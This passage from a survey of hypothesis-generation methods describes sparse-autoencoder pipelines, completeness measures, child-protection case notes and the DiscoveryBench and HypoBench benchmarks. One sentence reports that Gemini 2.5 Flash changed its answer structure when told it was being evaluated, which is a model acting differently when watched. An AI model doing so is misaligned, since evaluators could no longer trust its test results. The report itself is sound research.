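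Ĥ is the set of named hypotheses, B is a flexible predictor trained on the raw data, "naive" is a guess that ignores the data, and perf is predictive performance on held-out data. If the naive guess has an AUC of 0.50, the trained predictor 0.70 and the hypotheses 0.65, completeness is (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50), or 75%.

For the mug shots, Dell and Rambachan give 27% as the equivalent figure and conclude that most of what the predictor uses is still unnamed. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated this figure differently from the formula, as the share of variation in the network's predictions that all the measured features, including the people's guesses, explain together. Gender alone explains 19.5%, the other previously known features bring the total to 22.3%, and the two new features add only 5 points.

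The formula itself gives much higher figures, because it measures how well the features predict the judges' decisions. The last two rows of this table apply it to the published results:

| Measure | Two new features alone | All measured features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the network's predictions | 6% | 27% |
| Completeness by R², predicting judges' decisions | 18% | 66% |
| Completeness by AUC, predicting judges' decisions | 42% | 81% |

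The figures in the first row are lower partly because some of the variation in the network's predictions is error, which the features don't need to explain in order to predict judges' decisions. The features also contain some information missing from the network's predictions, and adding them to those predictions raises the variation explained in judges' decisions from 3.3% to 3.9%. The AUC figures are higher than the R² figures because, for weak predictors, the AUC's distance from 0.5 grows roughly with the square root of R². The 27% therefore describes how well people understand the network, and a completeness figure is hard to interpret unless the paper also states the measure.

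### Why text is harder to morph

The same recipe for text would start from a document, take a step in the direction that raises the prediction, and decode the result as a new document. Language models represent texts as lists of numbers, so the step is easy to calculate. But a direction in these lists usually mixes several concepts. A step that adds injuries to a caseworker's note might also change who is speaking and how formal the writing is. Sparse autoencoders separate the concepts better, but Dell and Rambachan report that changing a single autoencoder feature doesn't cleanly change the text.

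A researcher could instead ask a language model to rewrite the document, but would have to specify what to change, and that is the hypothesis the researcher is looking for. If the researcher only asked for a more serious-looking case, the model would rely on its prior about what makes a case serious, and the trained predictor would not be used.

Researchers have edited known attributes of texts, such as sentiment, by changing a model's internal representation. But Dell and Rambachan know of no clear case of anyone using a trained predictor to steer a language model to generate hypotheses.

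### What child-protection investigators write down

Duke University economist Baron and four co-authors, including Rambachan, used real documents instead of altered ones in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions in Multistage Systems* (2026). When someone reports that a child in Michigan may be at risk, an investigator visits the home, interviews the family, contacts teachers and doctors, and decides whether to open a case. The lecture by Dell and Rambachan describes the study's methods and results.

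An algorithm trained on administrative records did worse than 36% of the investigators in the study. The way those investigators used the records didn't explain their advantage, so the team looked for an explanation in the investigators' written notes.

They trained a predictor to estimate from each note's text whether the investigator opened a case. Simply comparing the notes with the highest and lowest predictions could have misled them, because the families in the two groups would also have had different records. A language model might then have rediscovered that families with long histories are more likely to face a case.

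The team therefore grouped cases by the risk a separate model had predicted from the administrative records alone. Within each group, they selected the notes with the highest and lowest text-based predictions, and a language model described how the two sets differed. Unlike a pair of morphed faces, these notes differ in many irrelevant ways, so the language model has to find what the notes in each set have in common.

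It returned five themes:

- corroborated harm or injury
- missing, ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse
- corroborated evidence that the child receives adequate care
- an absent caregiver, abandonment or an unstable placement
- a caregiver who involves the child in dangerous or exploitative conduct

One note, for example, reports that both children said they felt safe at home and that the water and electricity worked, which is evidence of adequate care.

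On held-out notes, the five themes had a completeness of about 84%, measured by AUC with the text predictor as the benchmark. The comparable figure for the mug shots is the 81% in the table above, not the 27%, although the 81% includes gender and other features that nobody had to discover. The 84% also doesn't account for anything important in the notes that the text predictor missed.

High completeness is also less surprising here than it would be for photographs, because the investigator who decides whether to open a case also writes the note. An investigator who has already decided may emphasise the evidence that supports the decision, so the themes could predict the decision well without having caused it.

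The better-performing investigators recorded corroborated evidence of adequate care 10.1 percentage points more often than the others, and ambiguous or contradictory evidence of abuse 7.3 points more often. Dell and Rambachan connect this with psychological research on confirmation bias, which found that prompting people to consider the opposite of what they believe improves their judgment. The notes don't show whether the better investigators look for such evidence more often or only write it down more often. Dell and Rambachan suggest a trial to test whether training the other investigators to look for it would improve their decisions.

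### Predicates inside the statistical model

In both studies, the researchers trained the predictor first and named its signal afterwards, and some of the signal was lost in the naming. *Explaining Datasets in Words* instead puts the predicates into the statistical model as its parameters. For a two-valued outcome, a classifier of this kind might be

log-odds(y = 1) = b + w₁h₁(x) + … + w_K h_K(x)

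where each hₖ(x) is 1 if predicate k is true of text x and 0 if not, and the weights w determine how much each predicate counts. The same 0s and 1s can go into other models. In clustering, a predicate such as "asks about COVID symptoms" can define a group of messages that would otherwise have a long list of numbers as its centre. In a time-series model, the predicates describe how the content of the texts changes.

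The weights are easy to fit, but the predicates are phrases, like the descriptions in the 2022 system, and can't be adjusted numerically. The algorithm first replaces each predicate with a direction in a numerical representation of the texts. Gradient descent then adjusts these directions in small steps to find the ones that make the model fit best. Finally, a language model compares texts that score high and low along each direction and describes the difference in a phrase, which replaces the direction in the model.

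This method uses the lecture's first three stages, but the result is a model made of phrases, so there is no separate black box to explain. Any signal the phrases miss shows up as a worse fit. The method also doesn't require a labelled outcome, since clustering can supply the directions.

To test the algorithm, Zhong and his co-authors built problems whose best predicates they already knew. These covered clustering, classification and time series, and used five collections of texts, including news articles and legislative bills. They also applied the method to users' conversations with chatbots, to mathematics problems grouped by subject and to the question of what makes images memorable.

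Naming a direction has the same weakness as morphing text. A direction that improves the fit may mix several concepts, and a single phrase will then describe only part of it. This is one reason researchers turned in 2025 to sparse autoencoders, whose features are each meant to represent a single concept.

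## 2025 onwards: finding predictive features first and naming them afterwards

A trained predictor gives each text a single score, and a person or a language model then has to work out which of the many features behind the score matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HypotheSAEs, a method that learns a set of features from the texts alone, selects the few that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one in words.

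These methods run statistics on the whole dataset and show the language model examples only at the end. In the 2022 system, a pattern found in 2% of the texts would seldom have appeared in a prompt. A pattern that rare would appear in about 2,300 of the 114,000 speech excerpts that Movva and colleagues used in one test.

### Turning a text into separate features

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. HypotheSAEs uses an OpenAI model whose lists contain 1,536 numbers. Embeddings often predict outcomes well, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning on its own. Texts express far more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number carries parts of several concepts.

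A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites the embedding e as a list z of M features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from z:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc))
ê = W_dec z + b_dec

The W and b terms are numbers that the network learns. TopK keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative value to zero. Training makes the rebuilt embedding ê as close as possible to the original by minimising the squared distance between them:

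L = ‖e − ê‖²

Suppose a review says that the seats were cramped and the crew was rude. Before TopK, the features might be 3.1 for legroom, 2.4 for rude staff, 0.3 for lost luggage and −0.8 for food. With k = 2, TopK keeps only legroom and rude staff, and the network must rebuild the embedding from 3.1 times its "legroom" direction plus 2.4 times its "rude staff" direction. It can do this well for thousands of reviews only if each feature represents something that recurs across them. The loss doesn't require the features to make sense to people, but in practice many do.

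Some features may never be among the top k and so stop learning. A second term in the loss is meant to revive these inactive features by training them to predict the error that the active ones leave.

The settings M and k determine how specific the features are. A network with few features might have one for reviews that mention prices, while a larger one might have separate features for high and low prices. If the network is too large, some features become redundant or meaningless. Movva and colleagues chose M and k by testing how well the features predicted the outcome on a validation set. They used 4,096 features for speeches, with 32 active at a time, but only 32 features for one set of Wikipedia articles, with 4 active.

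### Selecting and naming

The outcome enters only in the second step, so the network can learn from texts that have no recorded outcome. A regression predicts y from all the features, with a penalty on the size of the weights β:

minimise (1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here Z holds the features of all N texts, and ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. As with word counts, the penalty makes most weights exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the desired number of features, usually 20, have nonzero weights.

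For each selected feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which the feature is strong and ten in which it is weak, and names a concept present in the strong ones and absent from the weak ones. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o mini then checks each name on 100 strong and 100 weak texts, and the program keeps the name with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of texts fitting the name that have the feature active, and recall, the share of texts with the feature active that fit the name.

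To test whether this check was worthwhile, the team generated ten names for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews. Across features, the best name had a median F1 of 0.79 and the worst 0.53. Together, the best names explained 76% of the variation in star ratings on held-out reviews, compared with 61% for the worst. For one feature, the best name was about disputes over billing or refunds, which predicted lower ratings, while the worst was about management trying to respond to a problem, which predicted almost nothing.

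### How much can a name lose?

A feature may predict the outcome while its name does not. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on this loss, which they call a triangle inequality. Let Z be 1 if the feature is active in a text and Ẑ be 1 if the text fits the name. The separation score, the absolute value of validity in Dell and Rambachan's version, is

S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|

and S(Z) is the same for the feature. If the outcome Y lies between 0 and 1, then

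|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ
δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Suppose a feature with a score of 0.30 is active in 500 of 10,000 texts, or 5%, and its name has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85. The name then fits 425 of those 500 texts. It fits 425/0.90, or about 472, texts in all, so 47 of them lack the feature. The feature is absent from 95% of texts and the name doesn't fit slightly more than 95%, so

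δ = (1 − 0.85)/0.95 ≈ 0.16

The name's score is therefore at least about 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14.

That is close to the worst case, in which the 75 texts that the name misses all have the highest possible outcome and the 47 it wrongly includes all have the lowest. If the outcome depended only on the feature, the name would score about 0.27. A name can also score higher than its feature if the outcome depends on the named concept and the feature tracks that concept imperfectly.

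The limit is often too loose to guarantee anything. If a name's F1 across a whole dataset is 0.79, its precision and recall can't both be higher than that, so δ is at least 0.21. Only one of the 15 significant hypotheses HypotheSAEs produced about headlines had a separation score above 0.21. The inequality explains why the method selects features first, then looks for accurate names, but only a test on held-out data shows whether a given name predicts the outcome.

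### Results against three other methods

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with HypoGeniC, with the predicate-based statistical model from *Explaining Datasets in Words*, and with BERTopic, a topic model that groups texts by their embeddings. A language model turned each of BERTopic's topics into a hypothesis.

Three tests had known answers. In one, the outcome was 1 if a Wikipedia article belonged to any of five categories, such as episodes of The Simpsons, and the methods had to name the five. Another used 15 categories, and a third used the subjects of congressional bills. Three other datasets had real outcomes: which of two Upworthy headlines drew more clicks, the star ratings of restaurant reviews on Yelp, and the party of speakers in Congress from 2005 to 2007. Each method produced 20 hypotheses for each of these three.

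| Measure on held-out data | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | Predicate model | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five Wikipedia categories | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| F1, 15 Wikipedia categories | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| F1, subjects of bills | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Significant hypotheses, headlines | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant hypotheses, reviews | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Significant hypotheses, speeches | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
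| AUC, headlines | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| R², reviews | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| AUC, speeches | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Cost, speeches | $1.29 | $0.19 | $69.92 | $11.02 |

On the tests with known answers, HypotheSAEs beat the next best method by an average of 0.06 in F1, but by only 0.02 on the bills test. On that test, a language model judged BERTopic's hypotheses closer in meaning to the right answers, scoring them 0.88 against 0.78 for HypotheSAEs. All three tests involve recognising topics, the task BERTopic was designed for.

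On the real datasets, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 hypotheses were significant, against 24 for the predicate model, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. A hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the outcome, with a p-value below 0.05/20, in a regression that also included the other 19. This test only partly penalises duplicates. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern bad service or rude staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, two hypotheses about rudeness that differ only slightly can both be significant.

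A hypothesis can also be significant in such a regression but nearly useless on its own. One of the 15 hypotheses for speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates", had a separation score of 0.01.

The gains in prediction are smaller than the gains in the number of hypotheses. HypoGeniC was 0.02 behind on speeches and 0.02 ahead on reviews. Its best hypotheses for reviews, such as that the writer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restate the rating. HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because by default it used GPT-4o mini to write hypotheses, while the other methods used GPT-4o.

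Movva and colleagues describe HypotheSAEs as more than ten times faster and cheaper than the two methods that rely on language models. On the speeches, it was about 30 and 50 times faster and about 9 and 54 times cheaper, although it used all 114,000 excerpts and the other two used 20,000. HypoGeniC and the predicate model need a language model to judge every training text, whereas HypotheSAEs uses one only to name the selected features and check the names. BERTopic was cheaper than HypotheSAEs. When the team skipped the check and used GPT-4o's first name for each feature, HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 and produced 14 significant hypotheses about the speeches instead of 15.

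### New findings on headlines and speeches

Researchers had already studied both the headlines and the speeches closely, so both datasets were a good test of whether HypotheSAEs could find anything new. For headlines, an earlier study had used a language model to generate five hypotheses, which people then validated. Those five predicted the winning headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding HypotheSAEs' 15 significant hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant alongside the original five.

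Several of the 15 make earlier findings more specific. Dictionary studies had found that negative words attract clicks and positive words reduce them. HypotheSAEs found that headlines about embarrassing situations or about someone confronting offensive behaviour got more clicks, while headlines about projects that help a community got fewer. Headlines that mention being surprised, shocked or unprepared also did better, with a separation score of 0.16, while headlines containing a question to the reader did worse (−0.12).

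Upworthy showed the competing headlines to readers at random, so the difference in clicks between two headlines for the same article is caused by the headline. The named feature may not be the cause, because the two headlines usually differ in other ways too.

For speeches, Movva and colleagues compared their hypotheses with 300 phrases that an earlier study by Gentzkow and others had linked to one party or the other. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Of the 100 hypotheses they generated, 33 were significant, and adding these raised the AUC to 0.74. When the regression included the phrase counts, 28 of the 33 remained significant.

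The phrase list shows that Democrats said "oil companies" more often, but not whether they were praising or attacking them. The matching hypothesis is that Democrats criticise oil companies or their practices. Another hypothesis is that Democrats criticise government spending by contrasting needs at home with actions abroad, which no two- or three-word phrase could express.

### Where the predictive signal disappears

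Movva and colleagues also measured how well they could predict the outcome from the full embedding, all the features, the 20 selected features, and the names of those 20. Predictive performance fell most at a different stage in each dataset. For headlines, going from the embedding to the features reduced AUC by 0.08. A larger autoencoder didn't help, perhaps because there were only about 14,000 headlines to train on. For reviews, most of the loss came from naming, which reduced R² by 0.06. For speeches, the only loss came from keeping just 20 of the 4,096 features.

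An analyst can use these figures to decide what to fix. A loss at the first stage calls for more texts, a loss at selection for more hypotheses, and a loss at naming for a better language model.

Dell and Rambachan found a clear loss from naming when they applied HypotheSAEs to survey answers about inflation. The economist Peter Andre and four co-authors had asked American households during the price rises of 2021 and 2022 why inflation was high. People read every answer and recorded the causes it mentioned, using 479 codes. Dell and Rambachan trained an autoencoder on the answers, selected 20 features that predicted how much inflation each person expected, and had a language model name them. They used 2,951 answers and held out 589.

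| Predictors of expected inflation | Number | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Background variables | 10 | 0.108 |
| Background variables and 20 features | 30 | 0.167 |
| Background variables and 20 named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Background variables and hand codes | 489 | 0.184 |

The hand codes add 0.076 to the R² of the background variables. The features add 0.059, or 77% of that, and the named concepts add 0.039, or 51%. Naming lost about a third of what the features had added. This completeness calculation uses the hand codes as the benchmark, so it doesn't show how much signal the codes themselves missed. Fitting 489 predictors to fewer than 2,400 answers may also have lowered the hand codes' score. Dell and Rambachan give no margins of error, and the test set is small, at 589 answers.

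Some of the 20 concepts match the hand codes, such as monetary policy, supply chains and government spending. Others predict expectations but match no code closely. These include blaming President Biden by a nickname, blaming pipeline shutdowns, and calling government payments "giveaways". The codes recorded what people thought had caused inflation, and some of the new concepts also capture how they talked about it.

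### Comparing like with like

The three strongest signs of a Republican speech in HypotheSAEs' results were the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", mentions of Senate committee hearings, and the scheduling of votes. Republicans controlled the Senate at the time, so they ran its daily business. These hypotheses are true but reveal little about what the parties disagreed on.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) lets the researcher specify background variables, or covariates, such as whether a speech is about policy or procedure. The method then looks for differences that hold among speeches of the same kind. It changes only the regression that selects the features and leaves the autoencoder and the naming unchanged.

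There are two versions, for two different problems. The first is for cases where the important differences lie in a small part of the data and larger groups obscure them. Xu and colleagues subtract the group's average from each text's value for every feature and for the outcome, then give texts from rare groups more weight so that every group counts about equally in the selection.

In the other, a difference reverses direction between groups. Suppose that before 2011, 20% of the bills in collection A and 5% of those in collection B are about mental health, and that after 2011 the figures are 5% and 20%. If both periods have the same number of bills, the overall share is 12.5% in each collection, and an ordinary regression finds no difference. Subtracting each period's average doesn't help, because the two opposite differences still cancel. The solution is to let the weight of each feature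 vary with the covariate:

log-odds(y = 1) = b + δc + Σₘ (βₘ + γₘc) zₘ

Here c is 1 before 2011 and 0 afterwards, and zₘ is the strength of feature m. The weight of feature m is βₘ for later bills and βₘ + γₘ for earlier ones, so in this example βₘ would be negative and γₘ would be positive and about twice as large in magnitude. The program keeps the features with the largest β or γ.

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on congressional bills that they had sorted into two collections, so they knew the right answers. For the reversal test, they assigned five subjects to each collection and swapped the two sets after 2011. For the rare-group test, they made the relevant social-policy bills scarce in one collection. For each test, the table shows a language model's judgment of how close the hypotheses were in meaning to the right answers, and the F1 score on held-out bills.

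| How the hypotheses were generated | Reversed difference | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HypotheSAEs selection | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.39, 0.23 |
| Weights that vary with the covariate | 0.60, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.21 |
| Group averages subtracted, rare groups weighted up | 0.45, 0.34 | 0.73, 0.53 |
| Language model shown texts with their covariates | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.06, 0.08 |
| Language model shown random examples | 0.42, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.23 |
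| Language model shown examples of the right answer | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.68 |

Each version worked on the problem it was built for and did no better than ordinary selection on the other. Researchers therefore have to know or check whether a difference is likely to reverse. When it does reverse, ordinary selection does about as well as naming the difference between two random sets of bills. Giving a language model the covariates didn't work either, even with a stronger reasoning model.

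There is little evidence from real data. The team applied the rare-group version to the speeches and to transcripts of mathematics lessons, and two specialists in each field rated the results from 1 to 5. For the lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how much of the lesson they spent managing behaviour. Ordinary selection produced hypotheses about enforcing rules and collecting items. The rare-group version instead produced hypotheses such as teachers having students explain concepts to one another in small groups.

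The raters rated the hypotheses that only the new version produced as more helpful (3.10) than those that only ordinary selection produced (2.50). But there were just five hypotheses in each group, and the team didn't report a significance test. For speeches, the raters gained little from seeing the results broken down by policy and procedure, since they could already tell which hypotheses were about policy. The method can also correct only for covariates that the researcher thinks to include.

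### Preferences and chatbots

The same three steps can explain why people prefer one chatbot answer to another. VibeCheck had a language model propose traits that might matter. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead trained an autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, so each feature describes a way the paired answers differ. It used only 32 features, with about four active for each pair. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after controlling for its length.

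They applied this to seven datasets that developers use to train models on human preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was later called, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. In Anthropic's dataset for training harmless assistants, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, which annotators in other datasets rated lower. Mixing these datasets therefore trains a model on contradictory preferences. When the team relabelled the LMArena examples that rewarded unsafe answers, a model trained on the result scored 37% better on safety and no worse overall.

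The features recovered 84% of the embeddings' gain over chance in predicting people's choices, and 67% of the gain of a language model trained specifically for that task. Both figures are for the features' numerical values, before naming. As the inflation answers show, the names may preserve considerably less of that gain.

The team also checked the features against the reasons some annotators had written for their answers. A language model matched at least one of the four active features to the written reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

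Jiang and colleagues use an existing autoencoder with more than 61,000 labelled features instead of training a new one for each dataset. They pass every text through Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, and record the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the text. This suits repeated comparisons, because each text's features only have to be computed once.

They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 19 percentage points more likely to set out its thinking in a structured way when answering programming problems if it was told it was being evaluated.

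They also searched for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often, which doesn't require an outcome at all. The measure is

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −ln p(i, j)

where p(i) is the share of texts with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both. If two features each occur in 1% of texts and always together, NPMI is ln(100)/ln(100) = 1, and if they are independent it is 0. To leave out obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the team kept only pairs whose labels differed in meaning.

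In one test, researchers hid ten unusual texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method found the planted patterns. A language model that read all the texts found them only sometimes, and its answer changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. In the training data of the open model Tulu 3, the method found that mathematics problems in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to add the phrase when given problems in that format.

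### Are sparse autoencoders any good?

Meanwhile, other researchers were losing confidence in sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested them on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier trained directly on a language model's internal numbers did at least as well as one trained on the autoencoder's features, even when the data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

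Wu and colleagues reached a similar result with 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting whether a text contained a concept. Asking a model to talk about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, also worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

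Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that these tests all start from a known concept. Once someone has decided to look for basketball players or make the model talk about the bridge, many good tools can do it. In hypothesis generation, the concept is what researchers are trying to find. A researcher may know what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks, and a classifier for surprise is no use until someone thinks to test it. An autoencoder supplies a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and specific enough to be informative.

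They also argue that a feature's errors matter less in discovery than in detection. A feature that misses half the headlines expressing surprise makes a poor detector. But once researchers have named the feature "surprise", they can discard it and have a language model check every headline for surprise.

The five researchers who make this argument also developed HypotheSAEs. They acknowledge two objections. Acting on known concepts may be more important than discovering unknown ones, in which case success at discovery wouldn't justify more work on autoencoders. The division between the two tasks may also be too sharp, since some later studies found that autoencoders can steer models well if researchers choose the right features.

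The point about errors also has a gap, because checking a name against the texts catches a false hypothesis but can't recover a concept for which the autoencoder never learned a feature. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the features containing less information than the numbers they come from. This loss of information limits discovery too, and the 0.08 drop in AUC for headlines shows that it can be large.

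The argument also depends on autoencoders being better at discovery than the alternatives. HypotheSAEs clearly produced more distinct hypotheses than the language-model methods of 2024, and at a lower cost. But when Kempf and colleagues compared chatbots in 2026, autoencoders and an improved language-model method performed about equally well.

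## 2024 onwards: benchmarks that test whether the hypotheses are correct

Accuracy on held-out data shows whether a set of hypotheses is useful, but not which of them are true. To check which are true, researchers need data for which they already know the right answer. They can take the answer from published research or make artificial data from a rule they choose, as in the 2023 SynD5 benchmark.

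### DiscoveryBench: recovering published findings

*DiscoveryBench* (Majumder, Surana and colleagues, 2025) has 264 tasks built from more than 20 published papers in sociology, biology, economics, engineering, the humanities and the study of science itself. Each task gives a model one or more tables of data, a description of the columns and a question, which the model usually has to write and run code to answer. One question is how urban land use affected the spread of different types of introduced plants in Catalonia. The answer is that it helped plants from farming and forestry spread more than garden plants.

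The team also used language models to generate 903 artificial tasks, because real ones were hard to obtain. Reproducing the analysis behind one dataset took up to 90 hours, and about 30% of these attempts failed. Of 785 entries in a public archive of research code, only three passed all the checks.

To score an answer, GPT-4 splits both the model's hypothesis and the published one into a context, a set of variables and a relationship. It then compares them part by part:

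HMS = 100 × context match × variable F1 × relationship score

In the hypothesis match score (HMS), the context match is 1 if the two hypotheses apply to the same circumstances and 0 if not, so a wrong context makes the whole score 0. The relationship score is 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for a relationship that is correct but too broad, and 0 otherwise.

One published finding is that socioeconomic status affects whether people finish college more strongly for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). Suppose a model's hypothesis is only that higher status makes finishing college more likely. The hypothesis includes two of the three variables and no wrong ones, so precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. If GPT-4 rates the context as correct (1) and the relationship as too broad (0.5), the score is 100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40.

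Three people compared pairs of answers for 100 tasks, and their majority choice agreed with the score 95% of the time. The score is therefore a good measure of how closely an answer matches the published one. It doesn't measure how the model reached the answer, and *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which reuses these tasks, cautions that a matching answer does not verify the analysis that comes with it.

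The table shows the original scores on the real tasks.

| How the model worked | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed without seeing the data | 0.0 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Wrote one program | 20.9 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Alternated between reasoning and code | 24.4 | 22.4 | 18.4 |
| Used separate planner, coder, analyst and critic | 20.8 | 20.4 | 11.6 |
| Received its true score and tried again | 24.6 | 23.1 | 22.5 |

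The models scored highest on economics (25) and sociology (23) and lowest on engineering (7) and biology (0), which need more advanced statistics. They also tended to stop at the first plausible result. One question was how the evolution of body length relates to the rate at which new species form. The model ran a simple analysis and reported a positive relationship with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The published analysis accounted for other variables and found no significant relationship, so the answer scored 0.

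Llama 3 scored 11.5 without any data, 60% of its score when it wrote a program, although Majumder and colleagues argue that the published hypotheses are too specific to guess. The model may have memorized some of the studies, which were public, or the wording of the questions may have revealed part of the answer.

Scores have risen only a little since. DiscoveryBench is now part of *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for research agents, where the best reported score was 33.7 according to *Agentics 2.0* (2026). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, reported 34.7 for Intern-S1-Pro, a large open model for science, 28.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 26.9 for GPT-5 Mini. Their own model, which has only 14 billion parameters, scored highest at 35.2. It had scored 20.0 before they trained it on data-analysis tasks with a reward for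 every step that a program could verify.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4o scored 13.2 in the new test and at least 20.8 in the old one whenever it could use the data. The improvement since 2024 is therefore probably larger than the rise from 25 to 35 suggests. None of these scores come from the strongest models of late 2026.

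### HypoBench: hiding a rule in artificial texts

DiscoveryBench gives the model a table, so someone has already decided what to measure. HypoBench, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in February 2026, includes the earlier step of finding the features in raw text. It has 194 datasets across seven real tasks and five artificial ones. The artificial tasks account for 184 of the datasets because the team made many versions of each at different levels of difficulty.

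In one artificial task, a model reads a social media post and predicts whether its author will vote Democratic, Republican or neither. To create the posts, a language model wrote five phrases of each of four kinds, such as policy stances and reactions to political events, and four templates with gaps for the phrases. A program filled every template with every combination of phrases, which gives 4 × 5⁴ = 2,500 posts.

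Each post has a list z of 0s and 1s that records which phrases it contains. The hidden rule turns this list into a probability for each outcome c:

p(y = c | z) = exp(β_c·z + α_c) / Σₖ exp(βₖ·z + αₖ)

The weights β are random numbers between −5 and 5, and the constants α are random numbers between −1 and 1. The outcome with the highest probability becomes the post's label. Suppose a post opposes tax cuts for corporations and supports social justice, and those phrases have Democratic weights of 3.1 and 1.4. With a constant of 0.2, the Democratic total is 4.7. If the Republican total is −1.6 and the third outcome's total is 0.1, the label is Democratic because that total is the highest.

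A program then turns the weights into true hypotheses about which outcome each phrase makes most likely and which it makes least likely. Since the weights are random, a true hypothesis may be absurd, such as "people who champion gun rights vote Democratic."

The college admission and shoe sales tasks use decision trees instead. A tree of depth 1 has one condition, such as whether the student has an A in maths. A tree of depth 2 adds a further condition that depends on the result of the first, so its rule might be that students need both an A in maths and a publication. In these two tasks, the model reads a plain list of the student's grades or the customer's clothes, so the features aren't hidden in the text. Even in the voting task, the features are short phrases that recur almost word for word. HypoBench is therefore only a light test of finding features in text, compared with real reviews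 or case notes.

### The hypothesis discovery rate

Liu and colleagues score the hypotheses with a hypothesis discovery rate, HDR, which multiplies two numbers:

HDR = FDR × RC

Feature discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the true features that appear in the generated hypotheses. Relationship correctness (RC) is the average rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the hypotheses describe the effect of the discovered features. GPT-4o makes both judgments.

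Suppose the rule uses four features and the hypotheses mention three of them, with relationships rated 1, 0.5 and 1. Then

FDR = 3/4 = 0.75
RC = (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.83
HDR = 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.63

The same result comes from adding up the ratings and dividing by the number of true features, 2.5/4.

In statistics, FDR normally stands for false discovery rate, which the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits. Unlike a false discovery rate, a feature discovery rate is better when it is higher.

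HDR also doesn't penalize wrong hypotheses. A model that writes four true hypotheses and sixteen false ones gets the same score as one that writes only the four true ones. GPT-4o counts a feature as found if any hypothesis mentions it, even if the hypothesis reverses the effect. Twenty hypotheses about a student with five listed attributes will probably mention all five.

Scores averaged over all difficulty settings and four models show the effect of this generous rule. The models are GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 ("DeepSeek" below).

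| How the model generated hypotheses | Features found (FDR) | Relationships right (RC) | HDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without data | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| From one prompt of examples | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Refinement loop of Qiu and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

HypoGeniC found nearly every feature but described fewer than half of the relationships correctly. The models that saw no data still found 63% of the features. Part of HypoGeniC's lead may come from the number of hypotheses it keeps. It has a bank of 20, while the refinement loop writes five at a time, and a longer list can raise this score but not lower it.

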